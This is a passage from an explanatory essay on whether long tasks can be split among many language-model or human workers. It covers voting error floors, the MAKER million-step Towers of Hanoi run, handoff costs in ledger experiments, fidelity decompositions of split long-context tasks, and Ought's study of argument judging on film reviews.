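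In the example, a single voter has an error rate of 5.5% and the correlation between voters' errors is 0.12, which gives a floor of about 0.7%. Three voters reduce the error to 1.4%, and five reduce it to 0.8%. With nine voters it is practically at the floor, so paying for a thousand more would waste money.

The 0.7% floor applies to one step. If every step of a 100-step task had this floor, and the shared failures at different steps were unrelated, about 48% of such tasks would fail even with unlimited votes.

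The formula r × e holds only for this kind of all-or-nothing sharing. More generally, every question has its own failure rate, and unlimited voting turns a rate above one half into certain failure and a rate below one half into certain success. The floor is the share of questions on which a copy is more often wrong than right. An average error and a correlation are not enough to calculate that share. For example, suppose copies fail 30% of the time on about 9% of the questions and 3% of the time on the rest. This gives the same average of 5.5% and the same correlation of 0.12, yet there is no floor at all, because enough votes get every question right. Anchan and Sen prove that with these two numbers the floor can be at most 3.1%. To find out where it is, experimenters have to ask the same questions many times and look at the failure rate of each. (The one-half rule is for cases where all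 the wrong votes agree. If they are spread over several answers, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes.)

A floor of this kind is not a limit in principle, because other workers might not share it. The obvious test is to change the model family or the wording of the prompt and see whether the floor moves. If three families each had a floor of 0.66% but their errors were independent, a majority vote among them would fail on only about 0.013% of questions. If the floor moves when the family changes, the problem was the workers' skill, and if it moves with the wording, the problem was the tools. A floor that doesn't move could be a limit in principle, but different companies' models may also share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

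The budget can also be spent on longer thinking. Anchan and Sen compare many votes with a single call that gets the same total number of thinking tokens. At large enough budgets, the better method is the one with the lower remaining error, meaning the error that persists however many votes are added or however long the single call thinks. When more votes no longer help, a team may therefore still improve if each worker thinks for longer. But thinking tokens take up room in a worker's context, so this keeps the experiment's conditions the same only if the stated context limit already leaves room for them.

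Tang and colleagues proved in 2025 that a team's advantage over one agent grows without bound as the number of steps increases, and people often cite this theorem as a reason to divide long tasks. But as Anchan and Sen point out, the team in the theorem divides the task no further than the single agent does. Several agents answer each step independently, and a selector picks the right answer with a given probability whenever at least one of them has it. If each agent is right 90% of the time and the selector succeeds 99% of the time, three agents get a step right about 98.9% of the time. Over 100 steps, the team then succeeds 33% of the time and the single agent 0.003% of the time. The theorem is correct, but the gain comes from repeated sampling that is assumed to be free and to have independent errors. A single agent that could answer every step three times, with the same selector, would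 do equally well.

### A million steps without an error

The largest test of voting so far used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with a single mistake making the whole attempt fail. A player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Meyerson and colleagues chose 20 disks, which require at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests in 2025, reasoning models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, and almost never with more.

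The MAKER system assigns one move to each model call. The call receives the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several calls do the same step, and the system accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format and repeats the call, because such replies often indicate faulty reasoning. The run used GPT-4.1 mini with k = 3 and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

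The mathematics of the vote explains why such a small lead is enough. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini's shorter replies were wrong about once in 1,000. Without voting, the run would contain about a thousand errors. A lead of two votes lowers the error rate to about one in a million per step, so the run would still fail about two times in three. With a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. At this reply error rate, each extra vote in the required lead allows a task about 1,000 times as long.

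Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost law, the total cost is proportional to s × ln s, where s is the number of steps, because the required lead grows with ln s and the team pays for that lead at every step. The cost therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

The law depends heavily on giving each call only one step. If a call has to do m steps, its vote is correct only if every step is right, which happens with probability pᵐ. The cost then grows exponentially with m. With a 1% error rate per step, giving each call 1,000 steps multiplies the cost by roughly 20,000. So splitting a task too coarsely can by itself make the task look impossible to decompose at any affordable budget.

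The law also assumes that errors at the same step are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This test was too small to reveal much, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, even a correlation of 0.12 would produce only about one such step. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run would both be wrong at one or two steps at most. The number was much higher when the system accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these replies changed the average error rate only slightly but removed many of the shared mistakes.

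It didn't remove all of them. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. Each peg was written as a list of its disks from bottom to top, and one list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. Some of the calls took disk 14 to be on top and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the new position in two different ways, and the system counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer won, and further votes increased its lead. If one wrong answer had been more likely than the right one, more votes would have made the system more certain to choose it, and the run would have failed at any budget. That would have looked like a hard limit, although showing more clearly which disk was on top might have fixed it.

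#### What people supplied

People did the decomposition in this experiment. They decided that each worker should make one move and needs only the position and the previous move. They also put the solution method into every prompt. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the worker moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise the worker makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A worker who follows this rule doesn't need a plan or the number of moves remaining.

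The rule makes the puzzle much easier to split. Someone who doesn't know it has to work out which disks to clear away before the largest one can move, and then how to clear those, which requires keeping track of up to 20 nested goals. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding the method) from execution (carrying it out), and say that they tested execution. They also report that language models usually suggest this rule when nobody gives them one, so the model might have been able to supply it, but the million-step run doesn't test that.

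The run therefore refutes only the claim that small errors must ruin a very long chain of separate workers. When a task has a known method and a short, complete description of its state, such errors only make the work cost more. Ought's players, however, had to find the method themselves. The multiplication test is closer to their problem because the model proposes the splits itself. But multiplication has well-known methods that surely appeared many times in the model's training data, and the system's designers still set the number of parts in every split to two.

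Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into steps this small, or would take too much computation to split. They suggest treating the creation of each subtask as a step that the system can vote on. This is harder than voting on moves, because two good plans are rarely identical. The system would need a way to decide whether two plans are equivalent, and it could get this wrong too.

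### Waiting for prices to fall

Some budgets that are out of reach today will soon be affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. The full analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds a fall of about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, a team whose project costs 1,000 times its budget could afford it in about 2.7 years.

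*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, so a 1,000-fold shortfall would last between three and 4.3 years. It also cites measurements for two sets of mathematics problems, on which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. At 3.2-fold a year, the same shortfall would last almost six years. Since the rates differ so much between benchmarks, it would be better to measure the price of the subtasks in question.

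Falling model prices make claims about cost limits testable. If a protocol failed only because it had a thousandth of the budget it needed, the same amount of money should be enough in about three years, provided prices keep falling 13-fold a year. If the protocol still fails, the cost explanation was wrong or the shortfall was much larger than claimed. A newer model at the old price will usually be more able, so a success with one could mean that the first attempt failed for lack of skill. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing a cheaper model that does no better than the original on single subtasks, and spending the savings on more calls. Experiments with human workers can't be retested this way, because hourly pay doesn't fall as model prices do.

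How much a year of falling prices helps depends on how the cost grows. Under MAKER's cost law, each year a team could afford a task almost 13 times as long. With a tree whose size doubles at each level, the same saving pays for fewer than four more levels. In the example above, the protocol without a floor has an error of 15% at 256 times its starting budget. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 50,000 times that budget, or a little over four years of falling prices. Falling prices would never bring the other protocol's error below its 20% floor. The relay of 10³⁰ workers from Williams's theorem would take about 27 years to become as cheap as a single call is now, if prices could keep falling at this rate for that long.

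## Varying what each worker sees and passes on

A larger budget doesn't help a worker who never receives a fact they need. To test whether missing information is why a team fails, experimenters can keep the total work constant and change the information each worker receives. They can vary the context limit, the length of handoff messages, or the distance between parts of the task that depend on each other, such as a definition on page 2 and its only use on page 90.

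The most informative result is the shortest message with which the team still reaches its target, measured at several task sizes. If the same length is enough for small and large tasks, message length isn't the obstacle, and failures on the large tasks must come from the budget, the tools or the workers' skill. If the required length keeps growing with task size, the incoming message will eventually exceed any fixed limit on a worker's context. This conclusion applies only to the kind of protocol tested, since workers who can reread the material or ask questions may manage with much shorter messages.

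Halving each worker's context limit roughly doubles the number of workers and handoffs, so giving every worker the same thinking allowance also roughly doubles the total. A fairer comparison keeps the total allowance fixed and divides it among the workers.

### How fast the message grows

In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent holds a manual and another has the error code that determines which row matters. The protocol strongly affects how fast the number of tokens exchanged grows with the manual. Sending the manual as labelled rows takes 124 tokens for 16 rows and 460 for 64, or seven tokens for each extra row. Sending a compressed version takes about 20 tokens for 16 rows and about 240 for 1,024, or one token for every four or five extra rows. If the agent with the error code asks first, the exchange takes about 28 tokens for both the smallest and the largest manual.

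Someone who tried only labelled rows would greatly overestimate how long the messages have to be. Compressed messages grow about 30 times more slowly, though still in proportion to the manual. When one agent asks first, the messages don't grow with the manual, but the agents use more inference. With 1,024 rows, they used about 42,600 tokens per case this way, compared with about 5,100 when a fixed program sent the compressed manual.

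Experimenters also need to record how long the messages are, because senders may not use all the space they have. In the lookup task, seven labelled rows fitted into the 64-token limit, but the instructions told the models to send at most five, and the smaller model sent 2.8 on average. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, two agents had to check whether a product met an order's requirements for connector, capacity and temperature. The first agent had room for 21 tokens, and its three relevant facts would have taken 19, but its instructions recommended sending no more than two facts. The smaller model's messages left out the temperature requirement in 46 of 60 cases, which looked like a lack of space but was a tooling limit.

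### Thresholds and smooth declines

Suppose the next worker needs three account balances, but the message has room for only two. The worker has to guess the third unless the message is made longer. A sudden improvement at a certain message length therefore suggests that shorter messages left out particular facts. If that length increases as the task grows, a fixed message length will eventually fail under that protocol.

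A smooth decline at a fixed message length more often suggests a small loss at every handoff. If each handoff works 99% of the time, ten in a row work 90% of the time and 40 work 67% of the time. Voting or checking can reduce these losses, so they are a cost limit. But the average can also decline smoothly when each case has a sharp threshold. When a fixed rule sent the first seven rows of the manual, those rows either included the relevant row or didn't. They included it in 29 of 100 cases, so most of the 74 correct answers must have been guesses. With larger manuals, the average would have declined gradually towards the guessing rate.

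In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model to divide long documents among copies of itself, each with a context limit of 8,000 tokens. He measured both flat and declining curves with the same system. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
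| Tracking the values of variables | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Finding the most common words | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

For variable tracking, each copy reads the next part of the document, updates a record of the values and passes it on. If every handoff lowered the score by the same proportion, a score of 0.64 at 320,000 tokens would imply 0.80 at 160,000 and 0.89 at 80,000. The measured scores were close, at 0.84 and 0.92, although Sandlund used only five questions per task at each length.

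He attributes the decline on common words to the model's way of combining partial results, which loses information. Suppose three workers each report the most common word in their part. The first reports "apple", the second "bridge" and the third "drum", each found five times. "Cloud" appears four times in every part, so it is the most common word overall with 12 appearances, but no worker reports it.

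In the worst case, a full solution needs communication that grows with the vocabulary. If no word repeats within either half of a text, the most common word occurs twice overall only if the halves share a word, so checking whether it does means testing whether two lists overlap. This limit doesn't explain failures on documents where a few words clearly stand out, because workers could report more candidates for those documents and recount them in a second pass. Limited training may also have contributed, since the model's training documents were at most 14,000 tokens long.

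*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same amount of data and increased the team from two agents to 100. On tasks such as finding the largest number, where short partial results are enough, the best model still succeeded more than 40% of the time with 100 agents. On tasks such as sorting a list spread across the whole team, the success rate was zero with 50 agents or more. Sorting gets harder as the team grows partly because of the scoring rule, which requires every agent to produce the complete, ever longer list. But growth can't be the only problem, because with one of the models, teams of two already lost between 15% and 49% of the success rate of a single agent that saw all the data.

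### How far apart the dependent parts are

The distance between two related facts matters less than one might expect. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a text in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk it rewrites a memory of 1,024 tokens, which is all it keeps of the text so far. The larger of the paper's two models answered 80% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71% on texts of 3.5 million tokens, which take 700 rewrites.

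Yu and colleagues tested distance by splitting the facts needed for an answer into two groups, which in some runs they placed at opposite ends of the text. With texts of up to 448,000 tokens, both models scored two or three points higher on average in those runs than when the facts were placed at random. Changing the length of the memory between 256 and 4,096 tokens also made little difference. But models that weren't trained to read this way got much worse as the texts grew. Since the memory was the same length, they failed for lack of skill.

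Workers who know the question can pass on one short fact over any distance. Distance becomes a problem when they don't know which facts a later worker will need and have to pass on every fact that might be needed. For example, if a correction in an account ledger can cancel any earlier transaction, a worker starting halfway through needs a list of all the transactions so far. If corrections reach back at most 12 transactions, a list of the last 12 is enough, however long the ledger is.

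The maximum reach is therefore worth varying in an experiment. At ten tokens per transaction, a reach of 12 needs about 120 tokens and a reach of 100 needs about 1,000. The shortest adequate message should grow with the reach and stay the same when only the ledger gets longer. If it also grows with the ledger alone, the workers are probably passing on things nobody needs.

### The handoff tax

Anchan and Sen's model weighs the errors that a fresh context avoids against those that handoffs add. A step fails with probability ε(c) when the worker's context contains c tokens. They convert this into a loss

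g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

because losses can be added up. If the steps fail independently and their losses add up to G, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G). A small loss is almost the same as a failure rate, so a loss of 0.02 means a failure rate of about 2%.

Their example task is to reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds k = 400. A handoff note has s = 300 tokens. They assume g(c) = 0.002 + λc, where λ = 0.000005 is the extra loss per token of context.

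A single agent keeps everything in its context, and its failure rate rises from 0.9% on the first transaction to 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. A fresh worker who receives the instructions, a note and one transaction reads only 1,700 tokens and fails about 1% of the time, but the note may leave out something important. The handoff tax, h, is the extra loss from starting with a note instead of the full history, after subtracting the effect of reading less. Anchan and Sen set it to 0.02 for the illustration.

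A fresh worker's step then costs 0.0305 including the handoff, and the single agent's steps cost more than this from the 12th onwards. Splitting doesn't win overall at that point, because the team has already paid for ten handoffs that weren't worth it and has to make up for them. It first wins at the depth

L* = ⌊2(h + λs)/(λk)⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 is 21.5, so L* is 22. At 22 transactions, both methods succeed about 52% of the time. At 100, the single agent succeeds about twice in 100,000 attempts and the team about 5% of the time.

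The team does even better if each worker handles several transactions. The best number is about √(2h/(λk)), or 4.5 in this example. With five transactions per worker, success at 100 transactions rises to about 16%. Someone who tested only single-transaction workers would blame decomposition for losses that come from too many handoffs.

Like other comparisons with a single agent, L* doesn't show whether the team reaches a target. That depends partly on how small the handoff tax can get at the permitted message length. Even if workers made no other mistakes, a tax of 0.02 would reduce success to 14% after 100 handoffs. MAKER avoided this problem by passing on the complete position of the disks, so almost no information could be lost between workers.

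### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then ran a real version of the task with the model gpt-oss-20b. The ledgers contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and temporary holds on money. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from three to 12 steps earlier and gave only its identification number, so the worker had to find the amount in the earlier transactions or in the handoff note. The single agent and the team worked on the same 100 ledgers at each depth, and the team's workers handled five transactions each. If the distances were evenly spread, about 94% of the references in the later workers' transactions pointed to a transaction that a previous worker had handled.

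The single agent's failure rate per step rose steeply with the length of its context:

| Tokens in context | Steps that failed |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 7.1% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 11.2% |
| 13,000 to 16,000 | 18.5% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% |
| 30,000 to 36,000 | 59.8% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% |

Some of this rise comes from fees, which depend on the current balance and so carry forward any earlier mistake. Without fees, the failure rate still rises from 2.1% to 68%. The references didn't get longer, since 12 transactions take up fewer than 5,000 tokens at any point in the ledger. The agent failed because of everything else in its context, including its own earlier mistakes.

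To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen used 100 other ledgers. The model processed 12 transactions, then did the next five both with its full history and with only a note. It failed on 5.2% of steps with the history, 3.2% with notes averaging 137 tokens, 2.0% with notes averaging 183 tokens and 1.8% with notes averaging 255 tokens. The model did better with all three note lengths, but the comparison favours the notes because the history was about 4,600 tokens longer. After correcting for the difference in length, Anchan and Sen estimate a tax of 0.077 for the shortest notes, 0.026 for the middle ones and 0.015 for the longest.

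This is the pattern to expect if longer notes preserve more of what later steps need, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the middle notes runs from −0.11 to 0.16, which includes both zero tax and twice the estimate for the shortest notes. A different method of calculating the total tax for the middle notes, including failures to copy the balance, gives 0.067 instead of 0.036. The notes also never got long enough to show where the tax stops falling. The model used 255 of the 900 tokens allowed for the longest ones.

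Anchan and Sen used the failure curve and the tax to predict how often each system would process a whole ledger without an error. These figures exclude fees.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions are within nine percentage points of the results. The predicted crossover is at ten transactions, with an uncertainty range of six to 27. The theory predicts that the single agent wins on short ledgers, but nobody has yet seen this on this task because the shortest ledgers had 20 transactions. The experiment cost about $10 and took 27 minutes, so testing ledgers of five transactions would be cheap. Narrowing the interval for the tax tenfold would take about 100 times as many runs and cost roughly $1,000.

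The comparison matched the allowance per step but not the total work. At 20 transactions, the team generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. At 100 transactions, both generated about the same number of tokens, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread its growing history at every step.

The team's low success at 100 transactions isn't strong evidence that decomposition fails in principle. About 90 steps count in each ledger, and with short contexts the single agent fails on about 2% of steps. At that rate, independent slips would reduce success to 16% even with perfect notes. Voting on each step could remove many of these slips, and better notes might reduce the remaining losses at handoffs. The notes don't have to grow with the ledger, because references never reach back more than 12 transactions.

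### Two limits from the same calls

An earlier pilot by Anchan and Sen shows how much the apparent limit depends on what counts as a failure. They gave gpt-oss-20b the same 100 arithmetic problems twice at each of five context lengths and filled the extra space with irrelevant prose. The instructions at the top asked for the answer on the final line in a fixed format.

| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
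|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The model's arithmetic hardly changed as tasks got longer, but it increasingly left out the line the format required. At the greatest length, 51 answers lacked that line, and 47 of them still had the correct number. Splitting long tasks for this model therefore appears worthwhile only if answers in the wrong format count as failures, and then only from a depth of 103 steps, assuming steps of 400 tokens and a handoff tax of 0.02.

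Putting the format instruction next to the question may well remove the second limit, which would show that it is a tooling limit. Anchan and Sen predict this but did not test it. Experimenters can at least grade content and format separately, as Anchan and Sen did, before drawing conclusions about the task.

### Separating information from length

A larger context limit gives workers more information but also more text that can confuse them, so varying the limit alone can't show how much information the task needs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split texts of 128,000 tokens into pieces of between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best size was 16,000 tokens for answering questions about a text and 8,000 for summarising one. Larger pieces keep related facts together but are more likely to confuse the model, so a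 better model could have a different best size on the same task. Splitting worked poorly when the models had to identify a speaker from clues scattered throughout a script. A different way of combining the pieces might have helped, so this result doesn't show that the task can't be split in principle.

A long input can lower a worker's accuracy even when nothing in it is distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted tokens between the facts and the question and masked them so that the model couldn't attend to them. On a task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. GPT-4o stayed at 100% on the same task with 30,000 blank spaces, so the drop is due to the worker and not the task. These models are now old, so experimenters need to measure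 the effect again on the model they use.

Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy, in which a model first copies out the relevant facts and then answers from the copy in a fresh context. With about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays added, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The copy is a handoff note from the model to itself, and here it clearly worked better than the full text.

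A better design varies the length of the message and the amount of irrelevant padding separately. For a worker who has to process 2,000 tokens of new transactions, three conditions are enough:

| Condition | Note | Padding | New transactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Short note with padding | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Long note | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

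The difference between the first two conditions measures the harm done by length. The second and third have equally long contexts, so the difference between them measures the value of the extra information. The padding should come before the note so that the note stays next to the transactions in every condition. Experimenters can repeat the comparison with references that reach back 12, 25, 50 and 100 transactions. If the long note helps only when the references reach far back, the workers need the extra information. If the long note never does better than the short note with padding, the workers either don't need the extra information or can't use it.

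The type of padding matters too. The prose padding in Anchan and Sen's pilot barely affected arithmetic, while real transaction histories came with a steep rise in failures. Some of the padding should therefore be transactions from another ledger, which look relevant but aren't.

To test separately whether the message itself is reliable, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) suggests having one worker put a known answer into a message of a given length and another read it back. The workers have nothing else to do, so any errors come from writing or reading the message. If 5% of yes-or-no answers come back wrong, the paper's measure of reliability is 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9, where 0 would mean the reader is only guessing.

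## Replacing parts with perfect ones and tracing failures

A team can fail even when every worker receives the information they need. A worker may make a mistake, the aggregator may combine good answers badly, or the answers the protocol asks for may not contain enough to solve the task. Experimenters can't tell from the final score which of these happened, but they can find out by replacing parts in turn. They first replace the workers' outputs with correct ones and run the same aggregator on them. They then keep the correct outputs and replace the aggregator with the best one available. Any remaining error comes from how the protocol divides the task and what it lets workers pass on.

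### From three scores to three losses

Xu and colleagues express this as a formula for long texts cut into pieces. Let T be the team's score, W its score when the workers' outputs are correct, P its score when the aggregator is also the best possible, and M the score of a perfect answer. Then

T/M = (P/M) × (W/P) × (T/W)

The left side is the system's fidelity, the share of the full score it achieves. The right side multiplies the task fidelity P/M, the aggregator fidelity W/P and the model fidelity T/W, which measures the harm done by the workers' mistakes. The formula always holds because P and W cancel. The negative logarithms of these ratios are losses that add up to the total loss. Losses also add up this way in the handoff model of Anchan and Sen, who describe this work as the closest precursor to their model.

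Suppose a team answers 42% of questions about long contracts correctly. Replacing the workers' outputs with correct ones raises this to 60%, and also replacing the aggregator with the best one available raises it to 80%.

| Part | Ratio | Fidelity | Loss | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 80/100 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 26% |
| Aggregator | 60/80 | 0.75 | 0.288 | 33% |
| Workers | 42/60 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 41% |
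| Whole system | 42/100 | 0.42 | 0.868 | 100% |

The workers look like the biggest problem, though this depends partly on which part is replaced first. Suppose the best aggregator scores 50% with the workers' original, flawed outputs. If the experimenters replace the aggregator first, the aggregator's loss is only 0.174 and the workers' loss rises to 0.470, although the total is unchanged. Because the order affects how the loss is divided, it is worth measuring all four combinations of real and perfect parts. The task loss is the same in either order, since it depends only on the score when both parts are perfect.

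*Understanding LLM Failures*, a 2026 paper on errors in model reasoning, concludes that if replacing one stage of a system lowers the error, the system is sensitive to that stage, but the stage isn't necessarily the only root cause.

### Why low task fidelity is not yet a limit in principle

If the true task fidelity is 0.80, more votes, better workers and better aggregators can't raise the score above 80% while the split and message format stay the same. Low task fidelity is therefore the closest thing to a principled limit that an experiment can measure, but it falls short of one for two reasons.

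The first is that it applies only to the chosen message format. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks is to find a number of a given rank, such as the second smallest, in a long list. Suppose eight workers each get an eighth of a randomly ordered list. If each worker reports the second smallest number in its piece, even a perfect aggregator is right only about one time in eight, because the answer is among the reports only if the two smallest numbers in the list are in the same piece. If each reports the smallest number, the aggregator is right about seven times in eight. If each reports the two smallest, it is always right. The task fidelity is therefore about 0.125, about 0.875 or 1, depending only on the message format, and the best format adds just one number to each message.

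The second reason is that nobody can observe the best possible aggregator. Experimenters can only try several and keep the best score, which underestimates task fidelity if a better aggregator would score higher. A high score is much more informative than a low one, because if any aggregator reaches the target from correct outputs, the format must carry enough information. Xu and colleagues also define the ideal aggregator as the best one within a class of models, so a low value could mean only that no model in that class is good enough, which would be a skill limit.

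The correct outputs can make the split look worse or better than it is. The people who write them may leave out a detail that a better worker would have included. If they have read the whole text and know the answer, they may also include hints that no real worker could give, so they should see only the piece that the worker sees.

### Where splitting helped and where it hurt

Xu and colleagues did not run these replacements. They note that the three losses can't be measured directly from task scores, so they used indirect evidence, mainly how the score changed with the size of the pieces and how it compared with the score from a single call on the whole text. Their six tasks were looking up a value in a list of pairs, finding a number by rank, answering open questions, answering multiple-choice questions, summarising, and naming a masked speaker in a script.

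The table compares a single call on 128,000 tokens with the best result from pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Scores measure overlap with reference answers for open questions and summaries, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, single call | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, single call | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
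| Finding a number by rank | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarising | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Naming the speaker | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped on five of the six tasks. When the task was to find a number, splitting it let both models score well above a single call to the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33. But the table shows results for the best piece size on each task, and a bad choice could make splitting worse than a single call. On open questions, Llama scored 0.56 with a single call, 0.44 with pieces of 1,000 tokens and 0.41 with pieces of 64,000.

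Llama scored 0.04 at naming the speaker with the smallest pieces and 0.17 with the largest, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that this task depends on connections between pieces. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference, so the missing clues were probably not just at the boundaries. But a single call given the whole script was still wrong more than 80% of the time. Most of the error was therefore present without any splitting, and splitting had so little room to lower the score further that the experiment can't show much about task fidelity. A direct test would have people list the clues about the masked speaker in each piece, and then ask the strongest available model to name the speaker from those lists.

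The evidence on aggregators has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues compared simple instructions with ones that a planner model wrote for both the workers and the aggregator. The planner's instructions led to better results on finding a number and on multiple-choice questions, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to better aggregation. But when the task was to find the second smallest number, the planner also told each worker to report two numbers. The simple instructions ask each worker to solve the original problem on its own piece, so even a perfect aggregator usually can't find the answer. In terms of the formula, much of the planner's improvement on this task comes from the task fidelity of the new format.

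### Newer tests of single parts

All of these models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 817 questions about documents of at least 100 pages, supplied as page images. Splitting the documents scored 0.193 and a single request scored 0.204, while single requests on shorter documents scored 0.444. The study concludes that splitting lost the connections between pieces and that the aggregator couldn't recover evidence that no worker had reported. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the aggregator correct reports. Pieces could be up to 100 pages long and the average document had 121 pages, so most documents were probably cut only in two. Much smaller pieces might have given a different result.

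*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to the replacement design. It tests six models on 354 families of mathematics problems, on the separate milestones of a solution and on the whole problem with different levels of help. In the largest gap it finds, a model solves every milestone on its own, but no level of help gets it to solve the whole problem. Some of these cases may be failures to combine good parts, but the category also includes grading errors and solution outlines that leave out a connecting step, so some of the supposedly perfect parts weren't perfect.

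Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a chain of model calls loses when later calls don't receive the original problem. They gave mathematics problems to 21 models, each run as a chain of three or four calls. In one version, each call after the first received only the previous call's output; in the other, it also received the original problem. With Gemma 3 12B, a four-call chain solved 15.0% of the problems without the original problem and 55.5% with it. A single call solved 79.5%, so including the problem recovered most of the loss but not all. On a different set of problems, three models received a copy with nearly every word blanked out. This added many tokens but didn't help at all, so the benefit came from the problem's content.

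Much of this loss depended on a few words in the instructions. In a three-call chain, Bu and colleagues instructed the first call to list the problem's numerical quantities and its question. Showing the later calls the original problem then raised Gemma 3 12B's score by 36.5 points. When the first call also had to list "every relationship stated between them", the gain was only 7.0 points. An experimenter who had tried only the first version might have concluded that such problems are inherently hard to split, when the cause was mostly a tooling limit.

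They also showed the problem to one call at a time, in a chain where one handoff was known to lose information. For the same model, showing it to the call just after that handoff recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 recoverable points. Showing it to the call just before the handoff lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and accuracy fell slightly for all seven models on that set of problems. Xu and colleagues' formula assumes that better worker outputs never lower the average score. This result shows that improving what one worker sees can make the final answer worse, though it doesn't test that assumption directly.

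### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

Replacing parts with perfect ones shows how much each part's errors reduce performance on average. To find out what went wrong, researchers have to look at individual failures, as Ought did in a study of human workers published in January 2020. Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

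An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim. At depth 1, the argument was a set of quotations from the review. At depth 2, it was a set of subclaims, each with its own quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.

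No judge saw the review. Each judge saw one step and estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely its conclusion was to be true given the evidence. Judges of the main claim at depth 2 had to assume all the subclaims were true, so a mistaken judgment of a subclaim couldn't mislead them. At least four people judged each step, and a fixed rule combined their estimates. The system accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed.

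The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. After seeing the data, Ought chose a separate rule for each depth that accepted as many true claims as possible while ensuring that more than 80% of the claims it accepted were true. Ought's published counts for depths 0 and 1 include two extra arguments.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
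|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

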